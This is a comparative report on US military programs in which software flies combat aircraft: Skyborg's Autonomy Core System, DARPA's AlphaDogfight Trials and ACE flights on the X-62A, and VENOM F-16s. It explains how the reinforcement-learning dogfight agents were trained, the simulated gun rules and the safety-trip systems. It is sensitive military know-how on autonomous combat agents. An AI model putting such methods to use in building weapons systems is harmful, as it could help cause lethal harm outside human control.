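# Skyborg, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution and the VENOM F-16s compared

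## What was Skyborg, and which programs ran beside it?

Between 2018 and 2026 the United States military ran several programs aimed at having software fly combat aircraft. Skyborg, an Air Force program, built a software package meant to fly many makes of uncrewed aircraft. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, ran Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which used dogfighting to develop AI pilots and to measure how far human pilots trusted them. VENOM, short for Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model, fits ordinary F-16 fighters with equipment that lets such software fly them. Whether the three were successive steps towards AI combat pilots, as is commonly thought, depends on what each program built, who ran it and what it passed on.

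### The basic terms

In this field, an AI agent is software that reads the state of the aircraft and its surroundings and issues flight commands. Engineers usually train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the software flies a simulated aircraft many times, receives a numerical reward based on the outcome, and learns which actions earn the most reward. An ordinary autopilot instead follows rules that an engineer wrote, a difference that matters when judging how much "AI" a program contained.

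Air combat takes place either within or beyond visual range. Combat within visual range is called a dogfight. According to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024), a pilot in a dogfight tries to get behind the enemy aircraft, which is essentially a problem of three-dimensional geometry within the physical limits of aircraft and pilot. Combat beyond visual range relies on sensors and missiles. It first appeared on a large scale in the Vietnam War and has gradually become the main kind of air combat. According to *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (2023), a modern fight usually begins beyond visual range but may end at close quarters.

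The aircraft differ too. A crewed testbed is a research aircraft that software flies while a pilot sits in the cockpit, ready to take over. An uncrewed wingman is a drone that flies alongside a crewed fighter, and the Air Force wants to buy such drones and use them in war.

| | Skyborg | ACE | VENOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Air Force | DARPA | Air Force and DARPA jointly |
| Aircraft | Several makes of drone | Simulation, then the X-62A VISTA, a one-of-a-kind modified F-16 | Standard F-16s with an added autonomy kit |
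| Pilot aboard? | No | Yes, on the X-62A | Yes |
| Dates | October 2018 to 2023 | Begun 2019 | First F-16s arrived for conversion in 2024; flying since June 2026 |
| Question | Can one software package fly drones from different makers? | Can pilots come to trust software in a dogfight? | Can ordinary fighters become testbeds for AI agents? |

DARPA (2026) describes VENOM as a joint effort with the Air Force that began under ACE, and ACE's contractors designed the autonomy kit. Some descriptions are therefore too narrow in labeling VENOM a project of the Air Force Research Laboratory, the service's main research organization. The laboratory does help manage the program. Terry Wilson, who directs AI development and transition for its Autonomy Capability Team, is VENOM's deputy program manager. Two other Air Force units, the 53rd Wing and the 96th Test Wing, share the flying work, according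 to Air Force Materiel Command's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*.

### Why the Air Force started Skyborg

The Air Force Research Laboratory's planning and experimentation office set up Skyborg in October 2018 and in March 2019 asked companies what technology they already had to offer. The laboratory's *Skyborg program seeks industry input for artificial intelligence initiative* reports that Ben Tran, the program manager, had to get a prototype uncrewed combat aircraft into early operational use by the end of 2023.

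Planners wanted Skyborg because they expected that a war against an opponent of similar strength would require more aircraft than the Air Force could afford if they were all crewed fighters. They wanted its drones to be "attritable", meaning reusable but cheap enough to lose. Under the request to industry, the Air Force would first field an autonomous aircraft that met an immediate need, then use it to develop and test more complex AI, so Skyborg was never supposed to begin with a combat pilot trained by machine learning.

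In late 2019 the Air Force made Skyborg one of its first three "Vanguard" programs, a label for research projects it wanted to put into service quickly. The status brought joint leadership and a promise of more resources. Ordinarily a laboratory develops a technology and a separate organization later decides whether to buy it, but Skyborg had leaders from both sides from early on: Brig. Gen. Heather Pringle, who commanded the research laboratory, and Brig. Gen. Dale White, who ran fighter acquisition at the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center.

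### Separating the software from the airframe

The program's main product was the Autonomy Core System (ACS), its flight and mission software. Military aircraft normally carry software written for one type, so an autonomy program developed for one drone is of little use on another. Skyborg's engineers wanted a package that the government owned and could load into any uncrewed aircraft's mission computer. Aviation Week's *Skyborg's Time Approaching, U.S. Air Force Says* reports that the laboratory called the software suite ODIN, an acronym the Air Force declined to spell out.

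The whole package was meant to move from one airframe to another, and developers were meant to be able to add or replace individual applications without rebuilding the rest. A company other than the drone's builder could supply a better program for avoiding terrain, for example, or for handling a new sensor. Part of the purpose of this open system was to keep the Air Force from depending on a single supplier for upgrades. Military & Aerospace Electronics lists the requirements behind the design, including open software toolkits, flight computers separate from the sensor payloads, and automatic avoidance of other aircraft and bad weather.

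In May 2020, Leidos, a defense technology company, won the contract of about $28 million to design the system. Trimble reported in *AFRL Taps Leidos To Adapt Sea Hunter Autonomy For Skyborg* that the company would adapt the autonomy software of Sea Hunter, an uncrewed Navy ship.

A drone wingman running the finished system would detect threats in the air and on the ground, judge how close and dangerous they were, and identify options for attack or escape. It would follow rules of engagement set by its crewed teammates, according to *Skyborg*, a 2021 Air Force Research Laboratory fact sheet. If the radio link failed, the drone would choose from a menu of responses consistent with the commander's objectives. The Air Force said throughout that Skyborg would not replace human pilots and that people would remain responsible for lethal decisions.

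Matt Duquette, an engineer at the laboratory, described two ways to address the safety risk of flying unproven software. Engineers can use formal methods to prove in advance that the software will behave in certain ways, or they can check its behavior while it runs on the aircraft, which he called the more practical approach. Run-time checking suits a modular system because it lets less trusted modules share an aircraft with safety-critical functions.

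The Air Force set up a pool of companies to compete for the Skyborg drones. Breaking Defense's *Air Force Chooses Four Contractors To Compete For Skyborg Drone* (2020) named Boeing, General Atomics, Kratos and Northrop Grumman as the first members, with a combined ceiling of $400 million and no money yet released. Nine more joined soon afterwards, including Lockheed Martin, and Mayer's *AFLCMC awards Skyborg second phase* put the total at 13 under the same ceiling. The Air Force committed far less to prototypes, roughly $78 million in all. Boeing received about $25.7 million, General Atomics $14.3 million and Kratos $37.8 million, according to Mayer's *AFLCMC awards contract for Skyborg prototypes*.

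### The flights

Accounts of Skyborg often begin with a flight on December 9, 2020, at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, where a Kratos XQ-58A Valkyrie drone flew in formation with an F-22 and F-35s. The two fighter types use incompatible data links, so the Valkyrie carried a payload called gatewayONE to translate between them.

The Valkyrie drone flew in formation but failed to translate data between the F-35 and F-22. U.S. Air Force's *gatewayONE and attritableONE test moves joint force one step closer to "IoT.mil"* (2020) reported that the payload lost its connection shortly after takeoff and that the team met nine of 18 test objectives. Will Roper, then head of Air Force acquisition, blamed a connector that had probably come loose during the rocket-assisted launch, according to Air Force Times' *Here's why the Valkyrie drone couldn't translate between an F-35 and F-22* (2020). A second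 gateway on the ground passed data between the fighters instead. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Successful attritableONE (XQ-58 Valkyrie) return to flight test enables formation flight* reported that the flight met 80 percent of its objectives overall and all of those for formation flying. The two scores need not conflict, since the Air Force counted the objectives of the gatewayONE test and the laboratory counted those of the Valkyrie's flight.

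In 2022 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Wildly Successful' Skyborg Will Become Program of Record* nevertheless credited a Skyborg drone with linking the two fighters that day. The Air Force's own release from the week of the test contradicts this and is better evidence. The flight also probably did not test Skyborg's software. Neither official account mentions the ACS, and a Kratos official had told Breaking Defense that July that Skyborg was separate from the program then testing the Valkyrie. The drone showed it could keep formation with fighters, as a Skyborg wingman would have to do, but the announced record of the ACS starts the following spring.

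The ACS first flew on April 29, 2021, aboard a Kratos UTAP-22 Mako drone at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. The flight lasted two hours and ten minutes. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the software followed navigation commands, complied with geofences (map boundaries the aircraft must not cross), kept within the aircraft's limits and performed coordinated maneuvers. Scott (2021) counted three such flights by May 5.

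The June 24 test at Edwards Air Force Base in California was more informative because it used an aircraft from a different maker. The ACS flew a General Atomics MQ-20 Avenger for two and a half hours. A safety pilot brought the drone to steady, level flight by remote control, then handed over to the software, which repeated the behaviors from Florida. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Skyborg Successfully Integrates into Orange Flag Large Force Test Event* stresses that the team used the same software release on both aircraft, less than two months apart. This is good evidence that the package was portable, at least for basic flying such as holding a course and staying inside a boundary. It is harder to move a program that must exploit a particular aircraft's turning performance and sensors in a fight, and nobody had yet tried that in public.

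On October 26 the ACS flew two Avengers at once, up from one in earlier tests. The drones exchanged messages to coordinate their flight while a ground station monitored both, according to Edwards AFB's *Skyborg Demonstrates Unmanned-Unmanned Autonomous Teaming at Orange Flag*. The program aimed to have a crewed fighter work with several ACS drones, and the official announcements of all three 2021 milestones listed this as a future test.

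The announced flights were only part of the campaign. By 2022 the laboratory's team had run 16 live test events with the ACS on the Mako, the Avenger and the Valkyrie. None of the three aircraft came from Boeing, although it had a prototype contract. Matthew Niemiec, who led the experiments, concluded that using drones alone was too slow a way to develop combat software. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Modified NF-16 helps accelerate tactical autonomy development*, he argued for a mature aircraft with a safety pilot who could switch the software off, and estimated that this would allow ten times as much testing. The laboratory spent $15 million upgrading the X-62A for this purpose. The X-62A, which later carried ACE's agents, therefore received its autonomy equipment partly for Skyborg, as Casem (2021) had already reported in *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A*.

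### How much of it was machine-learned?

Officials routinely called Skyborg an artificial intelligence program, and the press called the ACS its "brain", but the public record gives little idea of how much of the ACS came from machine learning. Pringle's 2020 description, quoted in Davis's *Skyborg*, ranged from "simple play-book algorithms to advanced team decision making", with "on-ramp opportunities", or points where AI could be added later. A year earlier, Duquette had similarly called Skyborg a vessel for AI technologies that might start with rather simple algorithms for flying the aircraft.

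The flight reports fit the modest end of that range. Conventional, hand-written software can follow waypoints, stay inside a geofence and coordinate two aircraft by radio. The announcements of the 2021 flights mention no trained model, training method or learned behavior. The software may still have included learned components, either on those flights or in tests whose details the Air Force withheld.

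Maj. Ryan Carr, also of the laboratory, said in 2019 that his colleagues were inspired by what machine learning had done in games, but that they first had to work out how to fly it safely. Roper considered existing AI fragile and thought an adversary could easily confuse it in battle. On this evidence, Skyborg is best understood as an autonomy program built to receive machine learning, and its flights are not proof that learned agents could fly combat aircraft. ACE set out to test more directly whether they could.

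### The handover in 2022

In August 2022 White told reporters that Skyborg was ready to "graduate". The Air Force wanted to buy uncrewed aircraft, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), to fight alongside its crewed fighters. White described Skyborg as "the foundation, the stepping-off point" for that effort. He most valued the system's portability. Two aircraft from two companies had flown with the same core system, which persuaded him that autonomy was mature enough for CCA to go ahead.

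White ran the acquisition side of Skyborg, so he was not a neutral judge. The flights support his claim about portability. They offer much less support for the idea that autonomy was mature enough for combat, because no announced ACS flight had involved an opponent.

The Air Force's budget request for 2023 created a development line called Autonomous Collaborative Platforms, whose stated purpose was to mature the technology from Skyborg. The service planned to spend more than $100 million on that work over two years. When the 2024 request appeared, Defense Daily still described the line as a continuation of Skyborg's work.

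Caitlin Lee of the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, approved of the way Skyborg built prototypes quickly and tested them often. In the same Air & Space Forces Magazine article, she worried about the next step, because many successful military prototypes never become a program of record, an established purchase with its own funding. Lee warned that the Air Force could not just "stovepipe this AI in a program of record all by itself". Developers would have to keep integrating it with an aircraft and optimizing it for that aircraft. This is hard to reconcile with White's point. Skyborg's selling point was software that could fly different drones, and the more closely engineers tune software to one airframe, the harder it becomes to move to another. A modular design may reduce this problem by confining the tuning to a few components, but the 2021 flights were too simple to test that.

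Later in 2022 Kristen Baldwin, the Air Force's deputy assistant secretary for science, technology and engineering, confirmed that Skyborg would close as a Vanguard. DefenseScoop's *AFRL's Skyborg program gearing up for final software demonstration* reported that she told an online audience that one more demonstration would follow in 2023 and that the technology, including the software and its architecture, was moving into CCA. By her account, CCA would also inherit lessons from the tests. The Air Force Research Laboratory's summary page, *Skyborg*, now lists the program as successfully concluded. The 2019 plan had been to put a prototype combat drone into early service by the end of 2023, but the job of fielding an aircraft also passed to CCA.

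## What did the AlphaDogfight Trials show?

None of Skyborg's announced flights involved an opponent. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, which ran from September 2019 to August 2020, AI agents fought each other in simulation before any of them flew an aircraft. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* describes the contest as a feasibility study for ACE, and the organizers called it risk reduction. The trials let DARPA find out whether software could learn to dogfight in simulation before paying for test flights.

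*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is an account by staff of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the simulation and ran the events. DARPA wanted to find out whether an algorithm could learn to dogfight and whether a competition would speed up the work. It also wanted to attract companies from outside the usual defense industry. It chose eight teams, which competed without prize money: Lockheed Martin, Aurora Flight Sciences (part of Boeing), the Georgia Tech Research Institute, SoarTech, PhysicsAI, Perspecta Labs, EpiSys Science and Heron Systems. The smallest team had four people. Heron had about 30 and had earlier done a small testing job for Skyborg.

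At the first trial, in November 2019, many agents could barely keep a simulated jet in the air. According to Trevithick's *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (2020), the teams flew F-15s in that trial and F-16s in the second, in January 2020. By then, Col. Daniel Javorsek, who managed ACE, thought the agents' flying resembled the basic maneuvers that fighter pilots learn. The pandemic delayed the finals from April to August, and the teams held practice rounds in May and July.

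The finals ran online from August 18 to 20, in a format described in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Go Virtual for Final Event* (2020). On the first day each team fought five opponents that APL had written, and on the second day the teams fought each other. The top four competed in a knockout round on the third day, and the winner then fought an F-16 pilot.

### How a simulated dogfight worked

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023), by Lockheed's team, gives the fullest public account of the rules. JSBSim, an open-source program, calculated how an F-16 would respond to its controls. It accepted settings for the throttle and for the surfaces that roll, pitch and yaw the aircraft 50 times per simulated second. In much of the earlier research, the software chose from a set list of maneuvers or flew in a cruder simulator.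 In the trials, an agent had to fly the jet as well as fight, and it could not turn harder than the modeled F-16 allowed.

At each step the simulation gave the agent the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, with no sensor error added, so the agent never had to search for the other aircraft or estimate which way it was turning.

The gun fired no bullets. An agent did damage whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide extending from the agent's nose. (Heron's developers spoke of a one-degree cone, probably measuring from the center line to the edge.) With *d* as the distance in feet, the damage per second inside the cone was

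(3000 − *d*) / 2500

At 1,000 feet this comes to 2000/2500, or 0.8 per second, and at 2,500 feet it is 500/2500, or 0.2, so one second on target at the shorter range did as much damage as four seconds at the longer one. But the cone is only about 35 feet across at 1,000 feet, against 87 feet at 2,500, so doing the greater damage required very precise aim.

A fight ended when one aircraft had no health left or dropped below 1,000 feet, which counted as a crash. A fight with no winner after 300 seconds was a draw.

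### How Lockheed trained its agent

An untrained agent that moves the controls at random will almost never get an opponent inside a two-degree cone. If it earns a reward only for doing damage, it may never receive one and so never learn. Lockheed's engineers therefore used reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for behavior that should lead to success. Their agent gained points for pointing its nose near the opponent or closing in from behind, and lost points for flying too low or letting the opponent line up a shot.

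They used different mixtures of these rewards to train three separate policies, the learned rules that turn an agent's observations into actions. The "control zone" policy tried to stay behind the opponent, where the opponent could do little to shake off a pursuer. The other two would shoot from any direction, including head-on. The aggressive one was rewarded more for close shots and took more risk to get them, while the conservative one was rewarded equally for shots at all ranges and did more to avoid being hit.

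A fourth network, the selector, chose one of the three policies ten times a second, and that policy issued five control commands before the next choice. The team trained the three policies first and froze them so that they would not change while the selector was learning. Training each policy took up to a month on Amazon's cloud computers, and training the selector took up to a week.

The choice of opponents mattered as much as the rewards. Lockheed's team used curriculum learning, in which an agent starts with an easy version of the task and moves on to harder ones as it improves. The agent first fought simple scripted aircraft. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the team added stronger opponents, including earlier versions of the agent, and then arranged more matches against those it had trouble beating. Training an agent against copies of itself, called self-play, supplies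 opponents of about the right strength without anyone having to program them. Keeping old copies in the pool helps stop the agent from learning to beat only its latest version. By the end, the agent had trained against thirty other opponents as well as itself.

Lockheed's tests suggest that the combination helped. In 300 fights against three fixed opponents, its first selector-based agent won 52 more than it lost, and the version it entered in the finals won 134 more than it lost. But DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping can encourage unintended behavior and keep an agent from finding the best solution, because the designer has already specified part of the solution.

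The agent could win a fight on one computer and lose the same fight on another. When Pope and colleagues gave identical networks identical inputs on two kinds of graphics processor, the outputs differed by about one part in a million, and the simulation compounded that difference fifty times a second. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently but did not confirm it. They worked around this by cutting the values to fewer decimal places during training.

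This finding makes any single fight weak evidence of the agent's skill. It does not mean that the agent was poor on average, because small differences can decide an evenly matched fight. It also suggests that the agent may have trouble in a real aircraft, whose sensors and controls differ from the simulation by far more than one part in a million.

### What is known about Heron's agent

Most of what is public about Falco, Heron's agent, comes from interviews with its developers. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), the company's vice president, Brett Darcey, said the team had started with soft actor-critic, the same learning algorithm Lockheed used. When the agents stopped improving in early 2020, the team switched to proximal policy optimization and restarted the training. The reward was simple, based mainly on the angle and distance to the target. Darcey credited the victory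 to using reinforcement learning for everything from moving the controls to choosing tactics, whereas some rivals had mixed in hand-written rules (Host, *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win*).

Falco trained for about five weeks in a league of 102 agents with different rewards, networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports at least 4 billion training examples. It also mentions "billions of dogfights", but that cannot be right, because Darcey explained that the 4 billion were time steps, each lasting, he thought, a tenth of a second. A fight of the maximum length would contain 3,000 steps, so 4 billion steps would fill about 1.3 million full-length fights, or several million shorter ones. Darcey also said that Falco had 31 years of flight time, but 4 billion tenths of a second is less than 13 years. Either figure is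 far more flight time than a human pilot could accumulate.

Falco also issued commands only about ten times a second, while most of its competitors seemed to use all fifty available, its lead developer, Ben Bell, said in an online question-and-answer session covered by Aviation Today (2020). The lower rate made its flying smoother. It also gave Falco fewer chances to correct its aim, so the agent had to line up a path that would keep the enemy in its cone for the next few seconds.

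Falco's best-known tactic, which nobody had programmed, was to fly straight at the opponent and shoot. According to Darcey, the agents in the league became so good at conventional maneuvering that their fights kept ending in draws, and the ones that rose to the top had found a way to win on the first pass. In Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*, Bell said Falco would take a head-on pass with even a 51 percent chance of a kill.

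### The scores

In the 20-fight semifinals, Heron beat Aurora 17-2 and Lockheed beat PhysicsAI 13-2. Heron then beat Lockheed 16-4 in the final. Darcey admitted that the result might have been different a month or two earlier, when the other leading teams had caught up.

The pilot, known only by his call sign, "Banger", flew with the District of Columbia Air National Guard. He had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's selective course for weapons instructors. Falco beat him 5-0. A Navy F/A-18 squadron commander, writing for The War Zone, counted 15 valid gun shots by the agent and none by the pilot.

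Most of the fights ended at or soon after the first pass. In the fifth, Banger turned hard away from the head-on attacks and took the fight down towards the minimum altitude, where Heron's earlier agents had often crashed. He lasted longer but still lost. Aviation Week makes clear that the agents stayed fixed during the event, as the rules required, and only the human could adapt. Peterson (2020), in *Rise of the Machines?*, relays a mistaken report that the agent learned Banger's habits between rounds.

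Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5-0, according to Pope and colleagues. Javorsek co-wrote the paper, so this is not an outsider's account. The result makes it less likely that Banger had a bad day or that Falco had a unique trick. Lockheed's agent had lost four fights in five to Heron's, yet the two had the same perfect score against human pilots. Something both agents shared, whether skill or an advantage built into the simulation, must have been enough to beat the pilots.

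### Was it a fair fight?

Critics thought the simulation explained much of the AI's win. In FedScoop's *AI beat a fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight*, Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, called the event "totally AI theater". She suspected that DARPA had picked dogfighting because it was exciting and fairly easy to program. Tim Grayson, who headed the DARPA office responsible for ACE, partly agreed. He told Aviation Week that a dogfight is the kind of closed problem an algorithm can learn well, and that machines were still a long way from strategic judgment.

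Perfect information was probably the agent's largest advantage. Maj. Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, told Sandboxx News that the hardest part of a dogfight is seeing what the opponent is doing, and the simulation gave the agent that information. DeMay and colleagues list perfect information among the contest's "unrealistic characteristics". They had tried to compensate by giving Banger a display of the enemy's range, relative altitude and closing speed, but he still had to read it and react, while the agent received exact numbers. Darcey did not dispute the advantage, but said the aim had been to show that the technology deserved to be taken seriously.

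The head-on shots are harder to judge. Training rules forbid American pilots from passing within 500 feet of each other or firing from most head-on angles, so they do not practice the shot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports Banger's view that such rules shape a pilot's habits and that the agent exploited them. No enemy would follow these rules in a war, so in this respect Falco exposed a real gap in pilots' training.

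But the simulated gun also made the shot much easier than it is in a real fight. A pilot firing a real cannon has to aim ahead of a moving target and allow for range. In the contest, an agent only had to point its nose at the target, as if the gun were a laser. The Navy commander thought a real head-on gun shot would be unlikely to succeed, and it would also be dangerous. The Center for Public Integrity reports that Heron's agent sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, and a pilot who destroys an enemy at that distance may fly into the wreckage. The simulated fight ended at the kill, so the agents didn't face that risk. Lockheed's agent favored head-on shots too, which suggests that the scoring rules rewarded them heavily.

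Darcey answered that when opponents refused the head-on pass, Falco could still get behind them by ordinary maneuvering. The fifth fight against Banger supports him, though it is only one fight.

Banger sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset and replica controls. Bell accepted that this put Banger at a disadvantage, and the Georgia Tech team pointed out that fighter pilots do not usually train in virtual reality (GTRI, 2020). But the set-up also spared him the physical strain of the last fight, in which he made turns at nine times the force of gravity. In a real cockpit, he would have had to tense his muscles hard to stay conscious.

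Both sides had only guns, and each fight involved only two aircraft, although most air combat now happens beyond visual range. Javorsek accepted that dogfights were becoming less likely but saw them as a starting point for harder missions. That was a reasonable plan for a research program, but a win with guns is not evidence of how the agent would perform in missile combat, where it would have to find its enemy with imperfect sensors and decide when to shoot.

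### How much weight the 5-0 can bear

Five fights are a small sample. If two sides were equally good and the fights were independent, a given side would win all five about once in 32 attempts. But the 15-0 count of gun shots and Lockheed's matching result make luck an unlikely explanation. The results indicate that within a year several teams had trained agents that could fly a realistic model of an F-16 and beat expert pilots under these rules. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated for DARPA, gave a fair summary in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation*: "in this limited area, in this specific scenario, we've got AI that works."

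The result is weaker evidence about trust, which was the purpose of ACE. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) describes the goal as earning the respect of fighter pilots, and the agent seems to have done so. Banger said he could not honestly claim to distrust its aim, and the Navy commander wanted a similar system to help aim his own weapons. But these are two pilots' opinions, and the contest did not measure trust.

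Respecting Falco as an opponent is also different from trusting it as a teammate. Falco could not take instructions from a person. Darcey expected it to do badly in a two-against-two fight, because it would act as though its human wingman would make the same head-on passes, which no human would do. Work on that problem had hardly begun.

Javorsek said the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers". He told Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*, that pilots never trust simulation alone, and he estimated that even a finished system would need about ten years to reach a combat fighter. ACE's next task was to test how much of the agents' skill carried over to real aircraft. An agent first fought a dogfight in the air in September 2023, according to Fortune (2024).

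## How did AI agents come to fly real F-16s?

DARPA had planned to fly ACE's agents in subscale aircraft before putting them in a full-size fighter. It skipped that stage because the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California already had the X-62A VISTA, a fighter that experimental software could fly. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who by then managed ACE, estimated in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that this saved a year or more.

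### How the X-62A lets an agent fly

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 whose computers can change how it responds to the controls, so a pilot can feel how a different aircraft design would handle. The school had used it for more than two decades to evaluate flight control schemes, and an AI agent could take the place of one.

In 2022 engineers gave the X-62A more computing power and added the System for Autonomous Control of Simulation, which lets agents fly it. Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the aircraft, explained in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* that an agent sends its commands as if to a simulated model of the X-62A, much as it did in training, and the jet's flight controls carry them out.

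ACE's agents controlled the F-16 through its flight control computer, as human pilots do, using stick, rudder and throttle commands. The jet is unstable by design. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes a pilot's stick movement as a request to the flight control computer, which works out how to move the control surfaces and keep the jet flyable.

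A separate system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, the system disconnects the agent, stabilizes the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The Air Current reports that this system dates from the late 1990s and that engineers left it unchanged when they added machine learning. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and a safety pilot for ACE, found the trips disconcerting because for a moment the situation still seems to be getting worse. But they protected the aircraft well enough for the school to rate all these tests low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

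The trips let the school's engineers test an agent in flight without first proving it was safe. Col. James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, said that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine-learning agents for systems that keep an aircraft safely in the air. Skyborg's Matt Duquette had favored the same general approach of checking software as it runs. It is harder to apply to a combat drone, because every trip on the X-62A ends with a person in the cockpit taking over.

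### The first flights, December 2022

Agents from two programs flew the X-62A on 12 test flights between December 1 and 16, 2022. ACE's agents dogfought computer-generated opponents controlled by other AI agents. Agents from Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO), a team at the Air Force Research Laboratory, fought a simulated opponent one-on-one beyond visual range. All of the agents had to stay inside the real boundaries of the test airspace while they maneuvered against simulated aircraft.

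According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, engineers could switch between the two programs' agents in minutes, and pilots sometimes finished tests for both within hours of each other. The AACO team could fly an agent, update it using the flight data and fly it again within hours.

ACE's agents came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. EpiSci and PhysicsAI had competed in the AlphaDogfight Trials, which the Johns Hopkins laboratory ran, and Shield AI had bought the winner, Heron Systems, in 2021. A newer team from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology joined ACE in 2022. Search reports that the team trained a different kind of neural network for live flight within six months, whereas training for ACE could take years.

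Hefron said the December flights had no major problems but that some results differed from those in simulation. Lockheed's trouble moving its agent between computers had suggested this might happen.

### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. The teams began with defensive maneuvers, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That is probably their combined closing speed, at which they would cover 2,000 feet in little more than a second. The distance was still four times the minimum that training rules require, and much greater than in the closest passes of the simulated contest.

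The X-62A made 21 flights for ACE between December 2022 and September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the campaign. That average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight supports the school's claim that it could fly changed software without a long delay each time, though it doesn't measure how well the agents flew. Valpiani said that crews uploaded changes while the jet waited to take off and switched between versions of an agent in the air.

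In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*, officials declined to give the ratio of wins to losses, citing national security, and Hefron said the main purpose had been to show that such agents could be tested safely. Some accounts nevertheless say the AI won every fight. The web page *AI-Enabled F-16 (AFRL X-62A VISTA)*, for instance, reports five straight wins in September 2023. No official account supports this. Five straight wins was the score in the simulated contest of August 2020, and the writer has probably confused the two events.

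Officials' disclosures suggest a closer contest. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said the agents had "roughly an even fight" with an experienced F-16 pilot in 2024 engagements, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall*. Shortly before, Shield AI co-founder Brandon Tseng had told The War Zone that his company's fighter agent won 99.9 percent of its engagements. Tseng was promoting a product, and his figure does not separate simulated fights from real ones.

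An even fight would still be impressive for software in its second year of flying a real jet. The teams reported no violations of the training rules during the 2022–2023 flights, so the agents may also have had to give up the head-on gun shots that won many simulated fights.

### Two meanings of trust

ACE was also supposed to measure how far pilots trusted an agent to handle a dogfight while they managed the wider battle. Air Force test pilots flew L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physical responses, which gave researchers clues about whether the pilots trusted the AI. The Test Pilot School used simulators for another trust test in January 2023, and DARPA planned trust flights in the X-62A for later that year.

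Valpiani used "trust" differently when he described the September dogfights. He meant whether an agent achieved the goals of an exercise while following the safety and ethical norms that human pilots learn. The agents did well by this standard. They broke no training rules, and during the dogfights the safety pilots never had to use their own switch to disengage the AI, though this does not count the automatic trips. Valpiani said some of the agents' behavior had been unexpected.

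The dogfights are good evidence that the agents could fly within the rules, but not that a pilot would be comfortable leaving the fight to them. An agent could follow every rule and still leave the pilot too uneasy to look away from it.

### The agents did not have to find their opponent

In real flight, agents still had the perfect information they had been given in the AlphaDogfight Trials, although an enemy would not transmit its position. Search, an Air Force test pilot, explains that the X-62A's agent received the data it needed about its adversary's state directly, instead of working it out from sensors. The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* reports that the X-62A and the crewed F-16 exchanged data throughout their mock dogfight.

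By Search's estimate, an adversary's state may take fewer than 100 numbers to describe, whereas sensors can produce megabits every second. Sensor data can also be wrong or missing. A radar warning receiver may report a threat that does not exist, a radar can give ambiguous readings of range and speed, and an infrared camera may lose an aircraft that does not stand out against the sky. If the jet loses GPS, its estimate of its own position may drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. Designers have to decide how much of this data an agent should see and how much other software should process first.

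Search had a reason to stress the gap, because he was presenting his own training software, which he designed to let researchers try different sensors quickly. But the report of the data exchange supports his main point. The flights tested whether an agent could maneuver a real fighter against a human opponent, but the agent did not have to find that opponent.

### Adding sensors and threats to the X-62A

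The Test Pilot School began to address this in a project called HAVE HEAT, which finished in April 2026. For the project, the X-62A carried Lockheed's Legion Pod, an infrared sensor already used on fighters. The pod detects heat without emitting a signal, so it does not warn the target, and radio-frequency jamming does not affect it. An AI agent used the pod's data to steer the jet into position to intercept a T-38 jet trainer. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 such intercepts over eight flights.

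Chase Kohler, a spokesman for the test wing at Edwards, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that people had locked on to the targets in the earlier dogfights, while the AI did so itself in the new tests (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*). This seems to conflict with Search's description of an agent receiving its opponent's data directly, though the two men may have been describing different parts of the process. By either account, the earlier agents did not find their own opponents.

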